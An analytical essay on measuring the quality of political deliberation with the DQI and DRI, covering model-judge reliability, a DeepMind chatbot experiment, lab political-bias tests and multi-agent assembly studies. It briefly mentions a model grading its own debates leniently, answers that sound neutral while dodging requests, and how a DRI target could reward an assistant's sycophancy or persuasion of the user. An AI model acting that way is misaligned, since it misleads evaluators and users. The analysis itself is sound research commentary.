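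The unit of coding probably matters too. The DQI defines level of justification for one speaker's demands, and the judge in the chats scored one message at a time, but an average segment of a Knesset transcript contains about 52 turns by several people. Under the instructions for the original DQI, models had to assign the highest level that the text fully met. A model that follows this literally would give a segment a 3 if it contains two complete justifications anywhere, which many will. Another model might reasonably score the typical speaker and give a 1. Disrespect is easier to judge across a whole segment, since one shouted insult affects the entire exchange.

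The two studies also differ in language, models and statistics, and one compared two models from the same company while the other compared six from several. Nobody has yet varied only the length of the text. Coding the Knesset transcripts one turn at a time would be a simple way to test its effect. Liu's results show that short texts don't guarantee agreement, because the two people still disagreed about justification in extracts of at most 200 words.

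An assistant's reply falls between a chat message and a committee segment. It has one author but may be several hundred words long and contain several recommendations. A developer would probably get more consistent codes if the judge listed the demands in a reply and coded the reasons for each one separately.

### What agreement among models proves

Shizgal and colleagues argue that agreement among models is good evidence that a codebook is clear. Different organizations trained the six models on different data, so their biases should differ, and agreement on a code is unlikely to reflect one model's quirks. This is a fair argument about reliability. If the six models' scores for level of justification don't agree, a developer shouldn't trust any one of them to score it on similar material.

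Agreement among the models is weaker evidence that their codes are correct. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and go through similar post-training, so they may share biases. If all six took polite phrasing as a sign of respect, they would all give the same wrong code to Michael Fabricant's sarcastic "absolutely right". Shizgal and colleagues say they have not examined how the models' biases affect the codes.

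The DeepMind checks show that agreement among models can be misleading. For respect toward groups, the correlation falls from 0.76 between repeated runs to 0.32 between two models and 0.05 between a model and people. Running the same model again reveals only its random errors, because it repeats its systematic ones, so a developer who checked only repeated runs would have found nothing wrong with this category. Comparing it with a second model reveals some of the systematic errors, but not those that both models make.

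A model's agreement with human raters doesn't prove that it applied the codes correctly. The Prolific raters were not trained DQI coders, and Liu's trained coders disagreed with each other. When a model disagrees with them, it may sometimes be the one that applied the written rule correctly. The most convincing check would compare a model judge with several trained coders who agree well with each other and did not design the codebook, but none of these studies had such a group.

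### Context, tone and discussion

Steenbergen and colleagues wanted to know whether two coders who both knew the context of a debate would agree. Models often see much less of that context. Liu's prompt included the extract but none of the speeches before it, so the models had to judge how a speaker treated opposing arguments without knowing which arguments earlier speakers had made. They could not have told that Jane Griffiths's reply about complacency avoided Robert Syms's claim about progress. The DeepMind judge, by contrast, received all the earlier messages in the discussion.

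Implicit reasons are harder for a language model to code. Cheryl Gillan got a 0 because the coders doubted that other MPs could fill in her missing reason, but a model can probably think of a good reason for almost any demand. It may then credit the speaker with a link that no listener would have made. None of these studies tests for this error, but a developer could test for it with short messages whose reasons are obvious only to an expert.

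The 2003 index ignores tone of voice because its coders worked from a written record, so little more is lost when a model codes an assistant's written replies. Written tone still matters, and a model needs a lot of instruction to recognize it. For their proxy, Shizgal and colleagues added a rule about mocking questions, such as asking an official, "Until now you didn't need this?" An exchange containing such a question gets a 0 even if the official answers seriously. They refined this and their other clarifications on 21 exchanges that experts had reviewed.

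Automated coding also leaves out the discussion between coders. In 2003, Steiner and Steenbergen wrote down their reasons for each code, reread the speeches on which they differed, and settled on a code only when both were convinced. The automated studies combine scores arithmetically instead, which can produce a code that differs from every individual score. The DeepMind team averaged the scores from Gemma's three runs in each category and rounded the result. When the scores for counterarguments differed between runs, the gap was usually at least two levels. If one run codes a message as ignoring the other side (0) and two code it as responding neutrally (2), the rounded average is 1, the code for insulting the other side.

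A median or a majority vote would avoid that error but would still not show why the judges disagreed. The cases on which judges disagree are also the most useful for improving a codebook. Liu read the models' written explanations and found that the disagreements about counterarguments came from a few recurring situations, such as a speaker answering an objection that nobody has raised. Liu recommends rewriting the top code for counterarguments and adding worked examples from these cases. A developer could do the same by having two people discuss every reply on which the runs or models disagree and then revise the instructions.

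## Using the measures to evaluate assistants

Before using a judge to evaluate an assistant, a developer has to decide whether to score the assistant's replies or how people talk to each other after using it. An assistant can do well on one test and badly on the other. If an assistant asks a user good questions about rent control but recommends nothing, DQI coders have nothing to score, but the user may argue much better at the next tenants' meeting. Another assistant could earn a 3 for justification by giving her two linked reasons, which she then repeats at the meeting but can't defend when a landlord challenges them.

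### An experiment that scored the users

Haiwen Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind scored users' discussions in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They recruited people in the United States and gave each of them one of three policies to consider: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, making Medicaid conditional on work, study or community service, or letting local police use live facial recognition in public. Everyone read a short neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy. They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities:

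- Chatbot: they talked about their view with Gemma 4 31B, which had instructions to help them reflect.
- Written reflection: they wrote about their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason.
- Video: they watched an unrelated YouTube video, so that everyone waited equally long.

After a survey, each participant joined two others from the same condition for a ten-minute text discussion without AI. In total, 1,173 people in 391 groups completed the study, and a language model scored their messages on a version of the DQI adapted for online chat.

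The chatbot's instructions covered the same questions as the written reflection. They limited its replies to two or three sentences and told it not to argue for or against the policy. They also told it not to praise or validate the user's stance, and discouraged repeated use of phrases such as "that's a great point". The chatbot therefore had to avoid the compliments that earn top codes for respect. It also had little opportunity to make a demand, so coders using the 2003 rules would find almost nothing to score in its messages.

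The table shows the effect on the groups' total DQI scores as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A divided group started with at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy.

| Comparison | All 391 groups | 303 divided groups | 88 one-sided groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Chatbot and written reflection | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
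| Written reflection and video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

Discussion quality was significantly higher after the chatbot than after either alternative, both overall and in the divided groups. The effect is small to moderate. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot made no difference. Written reflection had no detectable effect on average quality. Neither the number of messages nor the share of irrelevant ones differed significantly between conditions, so the chatbot groups did not score higher by talking more or staying on topic better.

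It is less clear what improved, since no single category differed significantly between the chatbot and video groups. Level of justification was significantly higher after the chatbot than after written reflection (d = 0.27). But three comparisons in each of seven categories make 21 tests, and about one would reach significance by chance if the activities made no difference.

### Groups that disagreed and groups that agreed

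The evidence that divided groups benefited more from the chatbot is weaker than the table suggests. The chatbot's estimated advantage over the video was 0.27 DQI points in divided groups and 0.03 in one-sided groups. But the 95% confidence interval for the one-sided groups runs from −0.27 to 0.32, so the chatbot may have helped them just as much. A larger benefit in divided groups would make sense, since thinking about the other side should help most when the other side is present.

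The one-sided groups also mostly discussed a different topic. The percentages in Li and colleagues' paper imply that about 66 of the 88 discussed public broadcasting and none discussed Medicaid. The scoring rules may also have contributed. The judge gives a message 0 for counterarguments if it mentions none, and people who agree have few disagreements to resolve. They can still discuss absent opponents, but they have fewer natural opportunities to score on the index.

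Two participants who strongly opposed facial recognition illustrate how the chatbot could help. One, who had reflected alone in writing, asked the group, "What if I'm misidentified as a criminal?" and complained that local police stalked their wives and exes. The other had talked with the chatbot, which mentioned that supporters might see quick identification of suspects as worth the loss of privacy. This participant told the group that the technology could help catch criminals and find missing people, but that an agency with access to it could use it for anything. The first participant's messages averaged 3.80 on the DQI and the second's 7.40. Both still strongly opposed the policy afterwards. Li and colleagues chose the pair as an illustration, so the size of the gap is not typical.

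### What the design leaves open

The second participant's conversation suggests a reason to be careful about the result. The instructions let the chatbot introduce an opposing consideration, whereas people in the written condition had to think of one themselves. Participants who used the chatbot were also more likely to say they had looked up outside information, which the chatbot suggested doing when they asked factual questions. The improvement could therefore come from better reflection, extra arguments and facts, or both. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the written group a short list of opposing arguments.

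A second problem is that Gemma 4 31B was both the chatbot and the judge. If people picked up some of its ways of framing issues, it might have scored their messages too generously. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the groups similarly, which is reassuring, but both models come from Google, and high overall agreement does not rule out a small bias in favor of the chatbot groups. Comparing the conditions again using scores from another company's model, or from trained people, would be a better check.

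Everyone in each of the study's groups had done the same activity before the discussion. Outside an experiment, a person who has prepared with an assistant will often talk with people who haven't, and it is unclear whether she would raise the quality of the whole discussion. The study also doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, because the discussion began within minutes of the activity.

The survey results suggest the effect may be short-lived. Before the discussion, chatbot users rated their own understanding of their opponents' reasons higher than the video group rated theirs (d = 0.16). Afterwards this difference was no longer significant. Li and colleagues suggest that talking with other people gave everyone much the same experience, and that the chatbot only provided part of it earlier.

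An assistant could also raise the quality of discussion while pushing everyone toward one conclusion, so an evaluation based on users needs to track their opinions. During the seven minutes, 30.1% of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17.4% of people who watched the video. But by the end of the study, people in all three conditions had changed their views by similar amounts and in the same direction. This is good evidence against a large steering effect on these three policies, but weaker evidence about an assistant with a political slant, because this one had instructions to be neutral.

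Li and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and warn that their chatbot differs from ordinary commercial assistants, which mainly answer questions. A developer could use the same design to compare commercial assistants, but it would be expensive. The experiment had enough groups to reliably detect an effect of about 0.30. The difference between two commercial assistants is probably smaller than that between a purpose-built chatbot and an irrelevant video, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many groups. At the study's rate of roughly $10 per participant, an experiment of that size would cost nearly $50,000. A large laboratory could afford that for a major release, but not for a new version every day.

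### AI discussions with nearly identical scores

Scoring the assistant's own words takes much less work. Okuhara and Ito (2025), in *Evaluating AI Dialogue with the Discourse Quality Index*, scored discussions in which every speaker was a language-model agent. A facilitator led three participants, who had to agree on one meaningful way to enrich one's life. In each of ten conditions, the facilitator's instructions gave it a high or low level of one of five personality traits, such as agreeableness or openness.

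Five ratings from 1 to 10, for justification, respect, constructiveness, rationality and quality of participation, replaced the seven DQI categories. The rationality rating includes factual soundness, which the original 2003 index does not score, and no rating covers appeals to the common good. Each rating has only a brief description, whereas the original index has a rule for every code.

In every condition, the typical overall score was between 8.20 and 8.50 and respect was around 9. Okuhara and Ito conclude that AI discussions keep a consistently high quality whatever the facilitator's personality. But we would see the same scores if the judge gave almost any polite, coherent conversation an 8 or a 9. The study has no human discussions or deliberately poor ones for comparison, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The question discussed also involves no obvious conflict of interest,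 and scores might have varied more in a dispute over rent or immigration.

The only significant result was that facilitators with low agreeableness led slightly better discussions than those with high agreeableness (8.40 versus 8.20, p = 0.03). This is weak evidence that more critical facilitators draw out better reasons, though they might well do so. A test across all ten conditions found no significant difference, and agreeableness was one of five traits compared. If none of the traits mattered, five independent tests would still produce at least one result below 0.05 about 23% of the time.

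The sample was also small, with six discussions per condition (60 in total) according to the results, but three per condition (30 in total) according to the methods section. Even with six per condition, one or two unusual discussions could account for a difference of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

Claude ran the discussions and also scored the trial runs that Okuhara and Ito used to choose the number of turns. A model may be a poor judge of its own conversations. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, GPT-6-sol gave its own debates an average of 2.75 out of 3 for level of justification, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same debates an average of 1.95, so the paper's main results use only the outside judges' scores. GPT-6-sol may be lenient toward every model, which a developer could check by having it score other models' debates. Either way, a gap of 0.8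 points is large enough to change a comparison between assistants if each one scores itself.

### How laboratories test political answers

Anthropic and OpenAI have their own tests of how assistants discuss politics. These tests don't use the DQI, and they mainly measure whether an assistant treats political views fairly.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposing political perspectives, for example by asking for an argument for each party's health care policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on three criteria. The first is even-handedness, which means that both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. An assistant scores badly on it by writing three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The second is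 whether an answer acknowledges opposing perspectives, including through caveats, and the third is whether the assistant refuses the request.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness (97%), followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, in 46% of answers, and Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their usual system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), but GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic found that such prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, so small differences between these scores mean little.

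The Claude grader showed no obvious sign of favoring Claude, since it scored two competitors slightly higher. On individual pairs, it agreed with a GPT-5 grader about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two AI graders disagreed about some pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. GPT-5 sometimes counted such pairs as even-handed. This disagreement matters for any measure of political discussion. The graders differed most over Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on whether politely avoiding a request counts as engaging with it.

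Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Even-handedness improved because the model responded more fairly to requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledged opposing perspectives substantially more often than Opus 4.7.

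OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, one prompt is a neutral question about the role of the border, and another includes the claim that the country is being invaded. A GPT-5 model scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five kinds of bias, which the table below describes.

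The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier OpenAI models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias. Charged prompts produced a moderate amount, and liberal ones had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is much less informative about political conversations.

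### How the criteria relate to the DQI

| Laboratory | Criterion | Closest DQI category |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Even-handedness: opposing requests get equally good help | None, because the DQI codes one speech at a time |
| Anthropic | Opposing perspectives: the answer acknowledges other views | Respect toward counterarguments |
| Anthropic | Refusals: the assistant declines a political request | None |
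| OpenAI | User invalidation: the answer dismisses the user's viewpoint | Respect toward demands or counterarguments |
| OpenAI | User escalation: the answer amplifies the user's political slant | Respect toward groups, if the answer attacks a group |
| OpenAI | Personal political expression: the assistant presents a political opinion as its own | None |
| OpenAI | Asymmetric coverage: the answer leaves out legitimate views on an open question | Respect toward counterarguments, in part |
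| OpenAI | Political refusals: the assistant declines without a valid reason | None |

The largest conflict concerns the assistant's own opinions. OpenAI treats them as a form of bias, and Anthropic wants Claude to avoid giving unsolicited ones. Because the DQI codes only demands, its results for an assistant with such a policy will come disproportionately from the times when the assistant broke the policy.

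A different conflict arises when a user escalates. Suppose a user angrily demands that the city freeze all rents, and her brother has proposed building more homes instead. The assistant calls the freeze a brave stand against greed. OpenAI's test would penalize the assistant for escalating. The DQI would give it a 2 for respect toward demands because it praised one of the proposals, and the code doesn't measure whether the praise inflamed the conversation.

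None of the eight criteria corresponds to constructive politics or to appeals to the common good. This is reasonable for the laboratories' prompts, since a person asking for a persuasive essay usually isn't asking for a compromise, but a model could do well on both tests and still be a poor mediator. Even-handedness partly overlaps with level of justification because it takes depth and evidence into account, but it does so only by comparing two answers, so an assistant that defends both sides equally badly can get full marks.

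However, the paired design could make the DQI more useful. Many of Anthropic's prompts ask the assistant to argue for a position, so the answers contain demands. A judge could code an essay for rent control and an essay against it, then compare them. If essays for rent control regularly get a 3 for justification and essays against it get a 1, the assistant is probably giving one side more help. If both essays give two linked reasons but one essay's reasons are much better, the test would miss the difference, though a grader who looks at the strength of the evidence might notice it.

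Equal scores are not always the right goal, though. When the evidence strongly favors one side of a factual question, an honest assistant can't support both sides equally well, so a test that expects similar evidence for both answers could penalize accuracy. Most questions of value don't raise this problem, but many political disputes combine questions of fact and value. The debate over rent control, for example, involves both how much it affects construction, which is a factual question, and how to balance current tenants against future ones, which is a question of value.

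### When a ranking is enough

Many decisions require only a comparison. A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant, or deciding whether to keep a new system prompt, needs to know only which option does better on the same prompts. So does a council choosing between two suppliers. A comparison was also enough for the DeepMind experiment, which tested whether people discuss policies better after using the chatbot than after using an alternative.

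Comparing assistants requires a scale that leaves room for their scores to differ. In Okuhara and Ito's study, respect scores were so close to the maximum that a better facilitator could hardly have improved them. Even-handedness may soon have the same problem, since a model that scores 98.3% has little room to improve. The scores must also come from the same version of the test. Anthropic notes that routine updates have changed the results for earlier models, so a developer should not compare a new score with one from an old report.

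Other decisions require an absolute standard. A city that wants an assistant to brief a citizens' panel has to know whether the best candidate is good enough. A regulator setting a minimum needs the same kind of standard, as does a company telling the public that its assistant is fair. The DeepMind results support the claim that the chatbot groups scored higher than the others, but not that they deliberated well.

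The meaning of a percentage score, such as 95%, depends on how strict the test is. Anthropic gives the example of a test that requires words like "although" to appear at the same point in both answers, which models would rarely pass even when they were fair. A test that checked only whether the answers were about the same length would be easy to pass and would miss slanted wording.

OpenAI staff wrote model answers to show what objectivity should look like, and even these did not score zero for bias. A developer who insisted on zero would therefore reject answers that OpenAI considers exemplary. The score these answers received is a more sensible target, provided that people across the political spectrum agree that the answers are fair. Otherwise the standard would reflect only one company's idea of fairness.

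## Whether a high score shows that people reasoned together

A group could pass any threshold on the DQI and still gain nothing from its discussion. Three neighbors discussing free buses might each give two linked reasons for their view, praise each other's objections and offer compromises, without ever connecting anyone else's reasons to their own choice. The DQI scores what people say, while political scientists measure the reasoning that discussion produces with a different index, the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI).

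### Agreement about reasons

The DRI measures meta-consensus, or shared understanding of how reasons bear on the options. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) describes the three types that Niemeyer and Dryzek distinguished in 2007: agreement about which values are legitimate (normative), which beliefs are credible (epistemic), and which options deserve consideration (preference). A driver could accept that cheap travel for poor passengers is a legitimate aim, that rush-hour buses are already full, and that free buses are a serious option, but still want the city to spend the money on roads.

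Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, give the example of an environmentalist who surprises her group by supporting nuclear power. She explains that she now considers climate change the greater risk. The others may weigh the two risks differently, but they can see how her view of the risks leads to her preference. If everyone in the group shares this understanding, members who weigh the risks similarly should mostly agree about nuclear power, and members who weigh them very differently should disagree about it. The DRI measures how closely a group fits this pattern.

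Niemeyer and colleagues criticize the DQI for treating good deliberation as good procedure, without checking whether people weighed the relevant considerations. They also object that it scores mostly individual behavior and adds up the results, whereas reasoning together is a relationship between people.

### How researchers calculate the DRI

Participants complete the same survey before and after a discussion. They rate or sort about 20 to 40 statements, called considerations, by how much they agree with each, and rank a smaller set of policies. At a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia, for example, one statement was against any development in World Heritage areas, and the policies ranged from closing the road to surfacing it with bitumen.

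Researchers then calculate two Spearman correlations for each pair of participants. A Spearman correlation measures how similarly two people order the same items, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. One correlation covers the considerations (C) and the other covers the preferences (P). In the version that Flechtner uses, the formula is

DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |ρ(C) − ρ(P)| over all pairs

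A group scores 1 if every pair agrees about the options exactly as much as it agrees about the considerations.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara discuss free buses. The discussion does not change how any of them rates the considerations, but Ben ranks the options differently afterwards.

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options before | Gap before | Agreement on options after | Gap after |
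|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Cara | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Ben and Cara | −0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

The average gap falls from 0.57 before the discussion to 0.1 after it, so the DRI rises from −0.13 to 0.80. Ana and Cara still rank the options in exactly opposite orders. The score rises because Ben's ranking now fits his reasons, which are close to Ana's and far from Cara's.

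Suppose instead that Ben and Cara had given in and copied Ana's ranking without changing their minds about the considerations. The group would agree completely on the options, but the gaps would be 0.1, 1.9 and 1.7, and the DRI would fall to −1.47. (Flechtner gives the range as −1 to 1, but very small groups can score lower.) Neither the DQI nor a count of how many people agree would distinguish this outcome from a consensus that everyone's reasons support.

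### Evidence from human groups

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the DRI for 19 forums, most of them panels of randomly selected citizens, and it rose in 16. The score for the jury on the rainforest road rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Its members largely agreed about the environment from the start but disagreed about the road. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this disagreement to misleading claims from both environmental and development interests. In a Swedish study, the DRI did not rise in a control group that completed both surveys without deliberating.

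Taking part in the forums raised the DRI by about 0.11 on average, and longer forums did not produce larger gains. Group building made the biggest difference, especially when participants worked out their own rules for the discussion at the start.

All 19 forums had a facilitator and followed standard deliberative principles, yet reasoning did not improve in three of them. This suggests that a sound procedure doesn't guarantee better reasoning. Niemeyer and colleagues did not score the discussions with the DQI, but they propose doing so in future research to find out whether groups that follow the norms of good discourse also reason better together.

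Flechtner cites two other studies of people as evidence that good process and good outcomes do not always occur together. Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2016) is about how the format of a discussion affects its outcomes. Knobloch and Gastil (2022) gives the claim only partial support. It uses surveys from 15 Citizens' Initiative Reviews, in which small panels of citizens study a ballot measure before the public votes. Participants' views of the process were strongly related to their views of the outcome, and only the link with opinion change was weaker. Opinion change is also a poor measure of reasoning, because people can become more extreme in each other's company. The evidence from people therefore shows that good discussion does not guarantee good reasoning, but it does not show how often one occurs without the other.

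### Five AI agents in a citizens' assembly

Flechtner's 2026 study is the largest test of this question with language models. In each discussion, five agents completed the DRI survey, discussed a topic for two rounds, and then completed the survey again. They spoke in random order and could see everything said so far. The study used 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and 11 model configurations. Nine were versions of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, some with extended reasoning, and two were groups that mixed models from different companies.

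Each configuration was tested on each topic under three conditions. In the first, the agents were given only a basic instruction to deliberate. In the second, they were also told to be respectful, reasoned and authentic, to consider the common good, and not to rush to consensus. In the third, they took the survey twice with no discussion. Each combination was run five times, for a total of 1,980 runs.

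| Measure | AI groups | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average AQuA score | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Standard deviation of AQuA scores | 0.12–0.13 | 0.43 |
| Change in DRI (AI groups with detailed instructions) | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| Diversity before discussion | about 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 to +0.37 | −1.21 |

The AI groups scored almost the same as people on AQuA. The difference was 0.04, about a tenth of the standard deviation among the human scores. The agents' scores varied much less than the human scores.

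The DRI results were much worse. Even with the detailed instructions, the AI groups gained about 30% as much as people did, and with the basic instruction their gain was not reliably different from zero. The largest gain on any topic, about 0.24, was on what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Scores fell on Swiss health care reform and on begging in Uppsala, where the values at stake are more contested. Flechtner warns that the results for individual topics are only suggestive.

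The 30% figure for the overall comparison is also less precise than it sounds. The 95% confidence interval is −0.004 to 0.076 for the benefit of the detailed instructions over no discussion, and 0.026 to 0.196 for the human gain. These intervals overlap, so the true difference could be small.

Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between two members' survey answers. AI groups started with about a third as much diversity as human groups, and mixing models from different companies raised the average distance only to about 9.5. In the transcripts, agents acknowledged each other's points and built elaborate policies together, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually developing different parts of the same view. Flechtner calls this deliberation "procedurally excellent, epistemically shallow" and compares it to the facsimile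 problem in moral reasoning.

### Agents with different outlooks

The agents may have been so alike because they all had the same instructions. Flechtner tested this in a pilot of 60 discussions, using three topics and two models. A program sorted the human participants' answers on each topic into five clusters, and a language model wrote a profile of each cluster's opinions, with no mention of age, occupation or other social characteristics. Each agent in a group received one of the five profiles.

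This raised diversity from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. One likely reason is that every cluster got one agent regardless of size. On energy policy, three of the five agents represented clusters that together contained only 5 of the 29 human participants.

The DRI still did not improve, and its change of −0.058 was not significantly different from zero. Agreement on considerations rose by 0.066, but agreement on options hardly changed. In the human assemblies, agreement on considerations rose by 0.077 and agreement on options by 0.104. Flechtner concludes that people adjust their preferences to fit the reasons they share, while models tend to adjust their reasons to fit their preferences.

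The conclusion about models doesn't follow, because the DRI would have gone up if the agents had brought their reasons into line with their rankings. In the pilot, the agents moved closer together on the considerations, but this didn't affect how they ranked the options. This may be partly because each agent was instructed to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in both the discussion and the survey, whereas people who join a citizens' assembly are free to change their minds.

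Flechtner also relies on a study of individual models by Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025). They had 54 models complete the surveys from 24 human deliberations and compared each model's answers with those of the 526 human participants. The models' average DRI was 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the participants, who did better in 19 of the 24 cases. But 31 of the 54 models performed about as well as people on average, and the newest models with extended reasoning were not systematically better than the others.

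This test was hard for the models because the people answered after deliberating, while the models had neither taken part nor read a transcript. A citizen who had stayed at home might also have scored below the participants, so comparing the models with people who had not yet deliberated would be fairer. Kreia Umbelino and Veri call their findings preliminary and think that using models to represent people deserves further study. Flechtner is more pessimistic about this use.

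### How fair the comparison is

AQuA was a questionable choice for scoring the discussions because its developers built it for single online comments, and an agent's turn in a simulated assembly is a different kind of text. The human benchmark is also a problem because no human group in the study has both an AQuA score and a DRI score. The AQuA scores come from Europolis, and the DRI scores come from the twelve citizens' assemblies. Those assemblies might have scored far above 2.98 on AQuA, in which case the groups that reasoned better would also have had better discussions. Scoring their transcripts, where they exist, would test this.

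People also had better conditions than the agents. Citizens' assemblies usually provide balanced information, a facilitator and time to reflect, often over several days, while the agents had two rounds of discussion. Some of the human gain may come from these advantages rather than from a greater ability to reason together. Longer forums did no better, though, which suggests that time alone isn't the explanation.

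The agents' similarity makes both of the other results harder to interpret. If five agents rate the considerations and rank the options almost identically, both correlations are close to 1 for every pair of agents. The gap between the two correlations is then small, so the DRI is high before anyone speaks and has little room to rise. The agents' slight divergence may also mean very little, because agents that start close together tend to move apart if their answers change at random.

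Flechtner regards the similarity as a failure in itself, because much of the value of deliberation comes from integrating views that really differ. This is a good argument against replacing a citizens' assembly with five copies of a model, but a weaker one against using a model to help people who already disagree. The pilot with profiles partly answers the worry about a high starting score, because its agents began far apart and still did not improve, but the pilot was small and had the problems described above.

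All the models date from 2025, and most of the companies have since released much stronger ones. The study of 54 models showed no clear trend, which is a reason not to assume that the newer ones do better, but someone would have to test them to find out.

Even with these reservations, the study supports the limited conclusion that a set of discussions can match human discussions on AQuA, an automated score for discourse quality, and still show little sign of improved reasoning on the DRI. Developers therefore can't use a good AQuA score in place of a measure of reasoning.

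### Doubts about the DRI

The DRI also has problems, starting with the survey. If the statements are so general that almost everyone accepts them, the score may be high before the discussion starts. If the survey leaves out a consideration that matters to people, their rankings may look inconsistent when they are not. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that scores are strictly comparable only between groups that took the same survey. Writing a survey usually requires long interviews and an analysis of media coverage, and Flechtner warns in a thesis that the lack of a standard procedure threatens the quality and comparability of results. Flechtner proposes having a language model draft the statements from news articles, which would save labor, but the survey could then leave out considerations that the model tends to miss.

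A second problem is that complete agreement gets a perfect score. If Ben and Cara copied Ana's ratings and ranking, the DRI would be 1. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that participants complete the survey in private, so they gain nothing socially by conforming. They also found that pairs who continued to disagree about both reasons and options became more consistent, which conformity can't explain. This is a good reply for human forums, but it is less reassuring for AI agents, which may copy what they have just read even though they have no social reason to conform.

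The score can also rise because people leave. At one forum on climate change, the more committed skeptics quit once they realized their views would not prevail, and the DRI of the remaining group improved. Niemeyer and colleagues interpret the skeptics' behavior as strategic. A developer who saw only the score could not tell whether an assistant had helped people understand each other or driven the dissenters away.

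The DRI is also neutral about content, so, like the DQI, it does not measure whether what people believe is true. Three people who all oppose free buses because they believe free buses spread disease can score 1. The DRI measures only a pattern in the answers, and Flechtner acknowledges that a model could reproduce this pattern without integrating anyone's perspective. Flechtner also acknowledges that the DRI does not capture power, recognition, or ways of communicating such as storytelling.

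Researchers are still revising the calculation. The DRI software, documented in Umbelino and Veri's *Methods for Deliberation Analysis*, offers an original and an adjusted formula and uses the adjusted one by default. It also includes a permutation test, which checks how often chance would produce a score as high as the one observed. The test is useful for small groups, where a few pairs can determine the result.

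Finally, much of the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Veri helped to develop the DRI, co-wrote the study of 54 models and was the first examiner of Flechtner's thesis. ZDA's *Triage against the Machine*, a Swiss research project on whether models can emulate human deliberative reasoning, also uses the DRI. These researchers know the DRI best, but any fault in it would affect all of their studies.

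### What endorsement shows

Flechtner similarly criticizes the Habermas Machine's reliance on endorsement. Participants' rankings show that the system is good at finding wording people like, but not that anyone took in another person's reasons. Flechtner calls the published result "underdetermined", without claiming it is wrong. People who had worked through their differences might endorse the same statement as people who had merely found a sentence they could all accept.

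The machine's developers can reply that they measured more than endorsement, since participants' own positions also moved closer together after mediation. The process therefore seems to have changed people's views. But this evidence still measures agreement on what to do, which can rise while the DRI falls, as it did when Ben and Cara copied Ana's ranking. To answer Flechtner, the developers would also have to survey participants' considerations before and after mediation.

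Flechtner also argues, less convincingly, that models' poor results on the DRI surveys cast doubt on a system that relies on predicting rankings. Kreia Umbelino and Veri asked off-the-shelf models for their own answers, whereas the Habermas Machine's reward model predicts other people's rankings. Participants then rank the resulting statements themselves, so poor predictions should lead to unpopular statements.

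Flechtner's distinction between tools and epistemic agents also provides some defense of the machine. A tool supports people who still judge the reasons for themselves, whereas a group treats an epistemic agent's contributions as reasoning that counts in its own right. Flechtner accepts using models as tools to summarize information, translate, or prompt people to reflect. The machine seems closer to a tool than Flechtner allows, because participants supply the opinions, criticize the drafts and can reject the result. If a council published the winning statement as the public's considered judgment, however, it would be making a claim about how people had reasoned, which endorsement alone can't support.

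### One user and one assistant

The DRI is hard to apply to an ordinary assistant because its formula averages over pairs of people, and there are no pairs when an assistant talks with a single user.

A developer could treat the user and the assistant as a pair and have both complete the survey. The score would show whether they agreed about the options as much as they agreed about the considerations. But the assistant could get a perfect score by copying all of the user's answers, so the target would reward sycophancy. It could also get a perfect score by talking the user into all of the assistant's answers. The formula does not favor an honest discussion over either of these.

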